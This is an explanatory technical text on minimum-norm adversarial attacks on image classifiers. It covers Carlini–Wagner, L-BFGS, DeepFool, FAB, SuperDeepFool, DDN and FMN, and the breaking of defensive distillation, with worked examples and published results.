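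The attacker wants the network to give x + r the chosen label t. This condition is of little use to a gradient-based search. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the label, so the condition has no slope to show which pixels matter. Penalty-based attacks replace it with a function h that is positive while the label is not yet t and falls as the image approaches class t. They then minimise a weighted sum:

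‖r‖₂² + c · h(x + r)

The weight c sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the distance. If c is too small, the sum is lowest at a point close to the original image, where the label has not changed. If c is too large, the distance has little effect on the sum, and the search may end further from the original than necessary.

The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 from the first section shows both effects. At (1, 1) the score f is 2 and the label is A, and the attacker wants B. Let h equal f when f is positive and zero otherwise. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives r = −(c/2)·(3, 1), which lowers f to 2 − 5c. With c = 0.2 the attack stops halfway to the boundary, at f = 1. With c = 0.4 it finds r = (−0.6, −0.2), the exact answer found earlier. For any larger c the minimum stays at that point, because h is already zero there and moving past the boundary cannot reduce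 it further.

Cross-entropy for label B, log(1 + eᶠ), instead keeps falling after the label has changed. The perturbed input reaches the boundary at c = 0.8, but at c = 2 it overshoots to f = −0.90, with a perturbation of length 0.916, 45% longer than necessary. With this loss, finding a perturbation close to the shortest one depends on choosing c well.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy and put the weight on the other term:

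minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t) over r, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients, and the box constraints keep pixel values within the valid range. They ran it with different values of c and checked each time whether the network gave the label t. They say they were looking for the smallest c that works, but this does not fit their formula, in which a small c gives distance little weight. The shortest perturbation should therefore come from the largest c that still produces the label. Carlini and Wagner describe the search as trying values of c, for instance by bisection, to find the closest adversarial example.

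For a convex loss this procedure would give the exact minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the result is only an approximation, but the procedure still found a close adversarial example for every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a 0 to 1 scale, less than two grey levels. On MNIST, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misclassify every digit. Gaussian noise sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

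The L-BFGS attack was reliable but slow. Goodfellow and colleagues note that its optimisation required so much computation that generating adversarial examples throughout training was impractical, which was one reason for wanting a one-step method.

### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but changed the penalty, the treatment of the pixel range and the optimiser. Their ℓ2 attack searches over a new variable w, with one entry per pixel value:

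x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · h(x′) over w

h(x′) = max(z_max(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ)

Here x′ is the attacked image, z_t is the logit of the target class and z_max is the highest logit among the other classes. While another class leads, h equals its lead over the target. With κ = 0, the penalty becomes flat once z_t reaches z_max, as in the linear example, and the remaining optimisation can go towards shortening the perturbation. The constant κ is a confidence margin. With κ = 20, the penalty keeps falling until the target leads by 20, which gives a larger perturbation and a misclassification with higher confidence.

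Carlini and Wagner chose this penalty after testing seven on MNIST. With random target labels, it succeeded on every image, and the perturbations had a mean ℓ2 norm of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its perturbations were 25% larger. Three penalties that used the softmax probabilities directly reached the target on only 44% to 55% of the images.

The reason is saturation. Suppose only two classes matter and the original class's logit exceeds the target's by d. The target's probability is then p = 1/(1 + eᵈ), and its slope with respect to d has size p(1 − p). This is 0.0066 at d = 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at d = 20. At d = 110 it is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero and the gradient disappears. The slope of the logit difference has size 1 in all three cases.

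Cross-entropy on the correct label, the usual loss in PGD, flattens in almost the same way. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy on the target label avoids this because the logarithm undoes the flattening, so the slope of the loss approaches 1 as d grows. It fails when the software rounds the target probability to zero before taking the logarithm.

Saturation also makes it impossible to choose one good value of c. For a softmax-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the loss term far outweighs the distance term. They traced this to how the target's probability changes between the two images. Its logit rose almost in a straight line (the correlation was above 0.9),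 so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that starts out flat. The logit's slope can vary widely even when the correlation is high, so this result is compatible with the gradient errors of over 250% that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 for any w. The attacker can therefore use any optimiser, including those that don't support bounds. Clipping the pixels after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because it changes the image after each update. Clipping inside the penalty causes a different problem. A pixel that has drifted to 1.2 counts as 1, and a small change to it has no effect, so the penalty's gradient cannot bring it back. In the tests, the choice between these three methods mattered less than the choice of penalty. The mean norm was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping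 after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the penalty.

The change of variables causes a small problem for fully black or white pixels. Such a pixel would need an infinite w, and the derivative of x′ with respect to w, 2x′(1 − x′), is zero there. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by stretching the range very slightly beyond 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, which gives each variable its own step size based on its recent gradients. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally small perturbations but took much longer. Because any of these methods can get stuck in a local minimum, the attack can restart from random points around the original image, no further from it than the best adversarial example found so far.

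An outer loop uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. On 70% of the images, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation norm within 5% of the best found, and on 98% the norm was within 30%.

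Finally, the attack must round the result to whole grey levels to produce a valid image. Rounding hardly affects an FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 levels, but it can undo a perturbation of one or two. Carlini and Wagner therefore round first and, if that spoils the attack, repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time. They report all their success rates on the rounded images.

### Counting the passes

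Each Adam step takes a forward and a backward pass. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 steps for each, or 400,000 passes for a single image and target. FGSM takes two passes, and PGD with 20 steps takes 40.

| Values of c tried | Adam steps for each | Passes for one image and one target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
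| 1 (fixed in advance) | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 (fixed in advance) | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Most of the 10,000 steps are a precaution. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps, so the second setting loses little. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* suggests fixing c when speed matters. This cuts computation by a factor of 20, but a value that suits one image may fail on another or perturb it more than necessary.

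Finding the easiest of the nine wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 image takes nine attacks, or 3.6 million passes at the full setting, and each random restart adds another complete run. A graphics processor can run the attack on hundreds of images at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of passes.

### Changing few pixels, or all of them slightly

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner minimise it by elimination. They first run the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. They then multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of h at that pixel, which estimates how much the change helped lower the penalty. They reset the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution to its original value, freeze it and run the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. They repeat this until the attack fails, then use the last set of pixels for which it succeeded. Each run starts from the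 previous solution, which keeps the total time close to that of a single ℓ2 attack on small images, though not on ImageNet.

The ℓ∞ norm is difficult to optimise because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient of the norm reduces only the first change. The second can then grow past it, and the search can keep alternating between the two. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a sum of the amounts by which the changes exceed a threshold τ, so that all large changes shrink together. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% after each round in which every change stays below it. They write that on ImageNet this attack can produce any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value. On average, though, the largest change was 0.004, or one grey level, for untargeted attacks and 0.01, or two to three levels, for attacks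 targeting the least likely label.

An earlier ℓ0 attack instead built up its set of altered pixels from nothing. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes two pixels at a time and sets both to full brightness. For each pair it computes α, the rate at which the target's output rises as the pixels brighten, and β, the combined rate for all other classes. It picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with positive α and negative β, and repeats until the label changes or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Pairs help because one pixel can offset the other's failure to meet a condition. For example, pixels with (α, β) values of (5, 0.1) and (−0.5, −6) each fail alone, but their sum, (4.5, −5.9), passes. On MNIST the attack reached the chosen label 97.1%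 of the time and changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. The search is impractical on ImageNet, where a photograph has tens of billions of pairs of pixel values.

### The test against defensive distillation

The Carlini–Wagner attack became known for breaking a defence that had seemed to work against JSMA. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed this defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It adapts distillation, a method of training one network on the output probabilities of another. They train a first network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 100. They then use its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. They set T back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

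They argued that a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, and that the weights retain this smoothness after T returns to 1. They acknowledged that the second claim still needed a formal analysis. Their measurements looked convincing. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undefended network. JSMA, limited to 112 altered pixels, almost stopped working, while ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

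Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a less favourable explanation for the tiny gradients. To produce confident probabilities after its logits are divided by 100, a network has to learn logits about 100 times as large. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, logits of that size saturate the softmax, and the gradient rounds to zero. But multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged, so it cannot move the decision boundary. The boundary may be as close as before, even though rounding has removed the gradient an attack would use to find it.

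They tested this by repairing JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax to restore the gradient. They also slightly changed the rule for ranking pixels and altered one pixel at a time. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of distilled cases and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed an average of 45 pixels, though they had tuned it for the distilled one. Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner ran their three new attacks on distilled networks. The logit difference works without modification because larger logits only make its gradient steeper, and the search over c compensates with a smaller weight.

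| Attack | Images | Success, undefended network | Success, distilled network (T = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 88.03% | below 1.5% |
| Repaired JSMA | MNIST | 86% | 96.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |

The mean perturbation norms for random target labels are better evidence than the 100% success rate in the last row. That rate alone is not enough to prove the point, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the perturbation was.

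| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. This slightly overstates their result on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the perturbations rose by about 80%. The perturbations were still tiny, since an ℓ2 norm of 0.60 over 3,072 pixel values is a root-mean-square change of less than three grey levels. When Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell steeply, as in the original experiments, but the mean distance found by the ℓ2 attack did not change with temperature (correlation −0.05).

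### Judging a defence by weak attacks

Papernot and colleagues defined robustness by the smallest successful perturbation, much as *DeepFool* does, but they estimated it with JSMA. By that estimate, the share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The estimate was only an upper bound on the true minimum, which may not have changed. It rose because JSMA had stopped working well. Testing with FGSM as well did not expose the error, because FGSM depended on the same vanishing gradient.

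Carlini and Wagner concluded that when an attack fails, researchers should find out why and look for a reason that no small change could make it succeed. Four years later, Croce and Hein made much the same repair by dividing the logits by a constant.

Carlini and Wagner also proposed a check that does not need the defended network's gradients. The attacker computes adversarial examples with a large confidence margin κ on an ordinary network, then tries them on the defended one. Nearly all the examples transferred at κ = 20 between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

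Dividing the logits by T should have made FGSM work against defensive distillation too, but the attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler methods than theirs, including a targeted gradient-sign attack, can defeat the defence.

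## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the network with a linear approximation, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point. On the networks they tested, it usually changed the label in fewer than three steps. DeepFool has no weight c to tune, so it avoids the search that makes penalty-based attacks slow.

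### From a flat boundary to a curved one

DeepFool starts from the shortest ℓ2 perturbation for a linear classifier with weight vector w, as in the first section:

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the score divided by the slope. A neural network has no single weight vector, but close to a point xᵢ its gradient ∇f(xᵢ) does the same job. DeepFool puts the gradient in place of w, takes the step, and computes a new gradient where it lands:

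xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

It stops when f changes sign, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

A one-pixel image is enough to show the calculation. Let x be the pixel's value, starting at 3, and let f(x) = x² − 1, with label A where f is positive. The nearest boundary point is x = 1, and the slope of f is 2x.

| Steps taken | x | f(x) | Slope | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
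| 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 | −1.333 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.778 | 3.333 | −0.533 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 0.284 | 2.267 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1.008 | 0.016 | 2.016 | −0.008 |

The steps get closer to 1 but never cross it, because this curve bends upwards and its tangent always reaches zero slightly before the curve does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. After three steps the total change is −1.992. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives −2.032, which takes x to 0.968 and changes the label. This perturbation is 1.6% longer than the minimum of 2.

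The published algorithm enlarges the perturbation only after the loop ends, but in exact arithmetic this loop would never end. Testing the enlarged perturbation after every step avoids the problem and, in this example, ends the attack after the third step.

### The link to Newton's method

For a one-pixel image, DeepFool is Newton's method, the standard way to solve f(x) = 0 by following tangents. In the table, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.667 to 0.133 and then 0.008. The method is fast near a solution because each distance there is roughly half the square of the one before, so the next step would leave about 0.00003.

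With many pixels, f(x) = 0 is a single equation in many unknowns, and every point on the boundary solves it. Newton's method then takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation, which is DeepFool's formula. Numerical analysts call this version of Newton's method the normal flow method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also describe DeepFool as gradient descent on f with a step size of f/‖∇f‖₂². The algorithm computes this step size at each point, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size or a budget.

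Newton's method can fail when the gradient is very small or changes quickly. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if the boundary is close enough and the gradient is never too small and changes slowly enough. Real networks may not meet these conditions. When Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, gave DeepFool up to 100 steps on an undefended MNIST network, it succeeded on only 75.4% of the images.

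### Choosing among many classes

A network with many classes has a separate boundary between the current label and each rival. Let gₖ be the logit gap, the amount by which the current label leads class k, and let wₖ be the gradient of class k's logit minus the gradient of the current label's logit. If the network were linear, the distance to class k would be

dₖ = gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂

DeepFool computes this distance for every rival and steps towards the smallest, with r = gₖwₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂².

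Suppose label A leads B by 2 and C by 1, and the gradient differences for B and C have norms √10 and 1. The distance to the boundary with B is 2/√10, or 0.632, and the distance to the boundary with C is 1. B's boundary is nearer, even though the gap is twice as large, because the gap closes more than three times as fast. Targeting the runner-up, C, would need a perturbation 58% longer. If the gradient difference for B is (−3, −1), the step is (−0.6, −0.2), as in the two-label example in the first section.

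The inputs that a linear classifier labels A form a region with flat faces, one for each class that borders it, and the attack projects the image onto the closest face. A real network's regions have curved faces, so DeepFool approximates them with a new set of flat ones at each step. The closest class can change from one step to the next, and the attack ends as soon as any class scores higher than the original one.

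DeepFool also avoids the saturation that stopped FGSM on distilled networks, because it uses logit gaps. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the gaps and the gradient differences by 100, so the distances and the steps stay the same.

### Other norms, and the signed step

For an ℓp norm with p above 1, let q = p/(p − 1). DeepFool divides each gap by ‖wₖ‖_q instead of ‖wₖ‖₂, picks the closest class as before, and takes the step

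r = (gₖ / ‖wₖ‖_q^q) · |wₖ|^(q−1) · sign(wₖ)

where the power and the sign apply to each pixel separately. At p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A larger p makes q − 1 smaller, which evens out the changes. With gradient entries of 3 and 1, the first pixel changes three times as much as the second at p = 2, but only √3 times as much at p = 3. At p = ∞, q is 1, the power disappears and every pixel changes by the same amount:

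r = (gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₁) · sign(wₖ)

In the example, both pixels fall by 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5, again the exact answer from the first section.

This is a signed step like FGSM's, but it changes each pixel by the estimated distance to the boundary instead of a fixed ε. FGSM takes the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, which is a sum of all the gradient differences wₖ, each weighted by the probability of its rival class. In the three-class example, C is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as B, so FGSM gives C's gradient difference more weight. DeepFool takes the sign of only the gradient difference for the class it estimates to be closest.

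### A backward pass for every candidate

Comparing distances takes a lot of computation because a backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. On CIFAR-10, a step takes one forward pass and nine backward passes, one for the logit difference of each other class. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a step takes 1,000 passes, so three steps take 3,000.

Programs usually compare only a few classes. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lists the number of classes to test as a setting, along with a maximum number of steps and a rule that stops the attack when its updates become very small. With the ten highest-scoring rivals, each step takes 11 passes on any dataset, so three steps take 33, fewer than 20 steps of PGD. The shortcut can miss the closest class, because a class with a low logit can still be near if its gap closes quickly. The number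 of passes also varies widely between implementations. For one library's DeepFool, Cinà and colleagues counted an average of 1,341 backward and 269 forward passes per CIFAR-10 image.

### Why the result is usually too long

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their search greedy and acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest one from the current point, but several such steps can add up to a larger change to the original image than necessary.

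Suppose f(x) = x₁x₂, the label is A where f is positive, and DeepFool starts at (2, 1) with no limits on pixel values. The nearest boundary point is (2, 0), which is 1 away. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), or (1, 2) at the start, so the first step lowers both pixels and leads to (1.6, 0.2). The second step leads to (1.575, 0.003). Enlarging the total perturbation by 2% gives (−0.433, −1.017), which crosses the boundary and has a length of 1.105. Most of the excess length comes from unnecessarily lowering the first pixel. DeepFool never undoes this change because its formula no longer uses the original image after the first step.

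Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for this fault in real networks by measuring the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at the boundary. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient there and the cosine of the angle is 1. In the example, the cosine is 0.92. On CIFAR-10, they measured 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.21 for a Wide ResNet and 0.14 for a ResNet18, where the angle is 82°.

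If the Wide ResNet's boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would make the perturbation almost five times as long as necessary. The actual excess is probably smaller, since the improved attack reduced the median norm on this type of network from 0.26 to 0.09, a factor of about three. The cosine may be low partly because the gradient turns sharply near the end point.

DeepFool can also go too far in its chosen direction when f bends downwards. For f(x) = 4 − x² and a start at x = 1, the tangent crosses zero at 2.5, although the boundary is at 2. The label has changed, so the attack stops there, with a perturbation 50% too long even before the 2% enlargement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested for overshoot by shrinking DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A perturbation that only just reached the boundary would stop working as soon as it was shrunk, but most of DeepFool's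 kept working until they had shrunk by about 10%.

The limits on pixel values cause another problem, because DeepFool ignores them during projection and clips the image only afterwards. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 and start at (0.2, 1), where f is 0.8. The projection leads to (−0.04, 0.92), and clipping moves this to (0, 0.92), where f is still 0.12. Each further projection pushes the first pixel below 0 and clipping resets it, so f falls by only a tenth per step, even though the classifier is linear.

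Finally, the published attack is untargeted. An attacker can easily make it targeted by replacing the search for the closest class with a fixed class, which also removes the extra backward passes. But the attack then no longer compares classes to find the nearest boundary.

### FAB: pulling the search back to the original image

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack that keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but uses it differently. FAB works for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and each iteration has four stages.

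1. FAB finds the closest class as DeepFool does, which gives a flat approximation of the boundary near the current point.
2. It projects both the current point and the original image onto this approximation. The projection takes the pixel limits into account. In the clipping example, it goes straight to (0, 0.8), the nearest boundary point within the limits.
3. It extends both moves by a factor η, usually 1.05, to help cross the boundary, and then takes a weighted average of the two end points. The weight α on the one that started from the original image is the current point's distance to the approximate boundary, divided by the sum of both distances, with a cap of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.
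4. If the label has changed, FAB saves the point if it is the closest so far, moves a tenth of the way back to the original image, and continues from there.

The weight α is small because the approximation is reliable only near the current point, and the original image may be far from that point. But the pull acts at every iteration, so its effect accumulates. For f = x₁x₂, starting from (2, 1), FAB first crosses the boundary with a perturbation of length 1.092. The next two iterations shorten it to 1.066 and 1.051.

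Stage 4 also corrects the overshoot on f = 4 − x². FAB's first step, with the factor of 1.05, reaches x = 2.575. The backward move brings x to 2.418, and the next linear approximation brings it to 2.024, which reduces the perturbation from 1.575 to 1.024.

After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to look for a closer point on the line between its best result and the original image. It can also restart from a random point at half the best distance found so far, in case another part of the boundary is closer. Croce and Hein added these changes to DeepFool one at a time, on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The weighted average improved the results both with and without the backward move.

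Like DeepFool, FAB is unaffected by the scale of the logits. On one CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits, FAB reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% with a budget of 8/255, while PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it at 90.2%.

Standard FAB still needs the gradient of every logit. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein proposed a version that aims at the boundary with a single other class, starting with the runner-up and changing the class at each restart, and counts any wrong label as a success. Using the ten highest-scoring classes, this version was almost always stronger than the standard one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always weaker on MNIST. Trying several classes in turn can therefore work better than relying on a linear estimate of which boundary is closest.

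### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

SuperDeepFool corrects DeepFool's direction with one extra projection. If r is the current perturbation and w is the gradient at x + r, the attack keeps only the part of r that is parallel to w:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The perturbation never gets longer, because a projection cannot be longer than the vector it came from. With several classes, w is the difference between the gradients for the label DeepFool has just reached and for the original label.

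On f = x₁x₂, DeepFool ends at about (1.567, −0.017), where the gradient is (−0.017, 1.567). SuperDeepFool then projects the perturbation (−0.433, −1.017) onto this gradient, which gives (0.011, −1.012). This restores the first pixel almost exactly and reduces the perturbation's length from 1.105 to 1.012. The label is still wrong, so the attack stops. If the projection had moved the image back across the boundary, SuperDeepFool would have run DeepFool again from the new point.

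Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several ways of alternating the two operations. SDF(m, n) takes m DeepFool steps and then n projections, while SDF(∞, 1) runs DeepFool until the label changes and then projects once. The norms and gradient counts in the table are for a CIFAR-10 network, and the cosines are for the three networks already mentioned.

| Attack | Median ℓ2 norm | Gradients per image | Cosine, LeNet | Cosine, ResNet18 | Cosine, Wide ResNet |
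|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The last version reduced the median norm by a third but computed a little over twice as many gradients. Repeating the projection did not help. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that each projection shortens the perturbation and so undoes some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. This is consistent with their proof that, under repeated projection, the perturbation either converges to a perpendicular one or shrinks to zero.

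A cosine of 0.72 is an angle of 44°, so even the best version does not meet the condition for a shortest perturbation on a ResNet18. It also stops at the first projected point with a wrong label, without checking whether a shorter perturbation would work.

### DDN: separating direction from length

Rony and colleagues set out to speed up the Carlini–Wagner attack rather than DeepFool. On MNIST, they found that the best value of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of 65,536, which explains why the search for it takes so long. Their decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack uses neither a penalty nor an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule sets its ℓ2 norm ε, which starts at 1.

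1. DDN computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scales it to length α and adds it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image has a wrong label, DDN reduces ε by 5%. Otherwise it increases ε by 5%.
3. It rescales the perturbation to length ε, clips the pixels to the valid range and, in the published tests, rounds them to whole grey levels.

The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and the attack returns the shortest successful perturbation. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of classes, because the loss is a single number. For a targeted attack, DDN lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising it for the correct one.

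On f = x₁x₂ from (2, 1), the first perturbation has length 1.05 and fails because it still points along the initial gradient. The second and third succeed, with lengths 1.103 and 1.047. The fourth, at 0.995, is too short to reach the boundary in any direction, but by then the perturbation points almost straight at the nearest boundary point. Steps along the gradient turn the perturbation until it is parallel to the gradient. SuperDeepFool's projection is meant to produce the same alignment.

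From then on, ε moves back and forth across the boundary. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each such pair of steps shrinks the norm slightly. Rony and colleagues chose 5% so that 100 steps could shrink ε from 1 to the smallest change an 8-bit image allows, one grey level in one pixel value.

### FMN: one method for four norms

DDN is hard to extend to other norms because it always rescales the perturbation to length ε. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, point out that this hinders the search, especially for norms that favour changing few pixels. Their attack, FMN, treats ε as an upper limit and shortens the perturbation only when it is longer. In ℓ0, where ε is a number of pixel values, it keeps the ε largest changes and resets the rest. FMN also has versions for ℓ1,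 ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

FMN brings back DeepFool's distance estimate to set the limit at the start of the search. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖r‖_p + g / ‖w‖_q

where g is the logit gap to the strongest rival and w is the gradient of that gap. The second term is the length of DeepFool's next step towards that rival. On f = x₁x₂, the first limit is 2/√5, or 0.894, exactly the length of DeepFool's first step. The second is 1.093, which is enough to cross the boundary.

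Once it has crossed the boundary, FMN adjusts the norm limit ε much as DDN does. It lowers ε by a fraction γ when the network misclassifies the current image and raises it by γ otherwise. After a success, it also caps ε at the smallest successful norm so far. The fraction γ shrinks during the run, so the search makes smaller and smaller moves around the boundary instead of continuing to change ε by 5%.

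Between these adjustments, FMN moves the perturbation along the gradient to reduce the logit gap, then applies the limit and the pixel range. Each step needs only one backward pass because FMN uses only the highest-scoring other class at the current point. FMN can also start from an image of another class, using a ten-step binary search to find a point near the boundary first.

With FMN, the user must still set the initial and final sizes of both kinds of step. *HO-FMN* (2024) tunes the attack's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule automatically. It also begins with no limit on ε, so the search can explore freely before shortening the perturbation.

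## Cost and effectiveness measured side by side

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS attack on six networks in 2015. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the image's, and the time each attack took to produce one perturbation.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s |
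| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 50 ms | 0.39 in 10 ms | 0.12 in over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 220 ms | 0.13 in 50 ms | 0.039 in over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 in 510 ms | 0.035 in 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | – |

The ImageNet attacks ran on a graphics card and the others on a laptop, so the times are comparable only within a row. On GoogLeNet, FGSM's perturbations were 25 times as large as DeepFool's and took a tenth of the time. L-BFGS produced perturbations 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's and took more than 30 times as long.

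DeepFool probably compared only a few of ImageNet's thousand classes. It took ten times as long as FGSM, which is enough time for about 20 passes through the network, far too few to compare all the classes.

### Why FGSM looked so weak in 2015

FGSM did badly partly because perturbations were measured in the ℓ2 norm. On a linear classifier with weight vector w and n pixel values, the smallest signed step that reaches the boundary is √n‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times as long in ℓ2 as the shortest perturbation. This factor is 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude and about 1.25 if they follow a normal distribution centred on zero. It rises to about 3 if eight pixels in nine have almost no influence and the rest have equal weights, because FGSM still changes the unimportant pixels by the full ε.

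On the four networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested in both norms, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2, but only 1.9 to 3.0 times as large in ℓ∞. There are no ℓ∞ results for the ImageNet networks, so it is unknown how much of the factor of 25 on GoogLeNet comes from the choice of norm.

The choice of ε also made FGSM look worse. DeepFool found a separate perturbation length for each image, whereas FGSM used one ε for the whole test set, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Suppose FGSM needs an ε of 1 grey level for the easiest of ten images, 2 for the next, and so on up to 10. It would then use an ε of 9 for all ten, although the nine images it fools need only 5 on average. The average perturbation on those nine would be 80% larger than necessary, even if every one pointed in the best direction.

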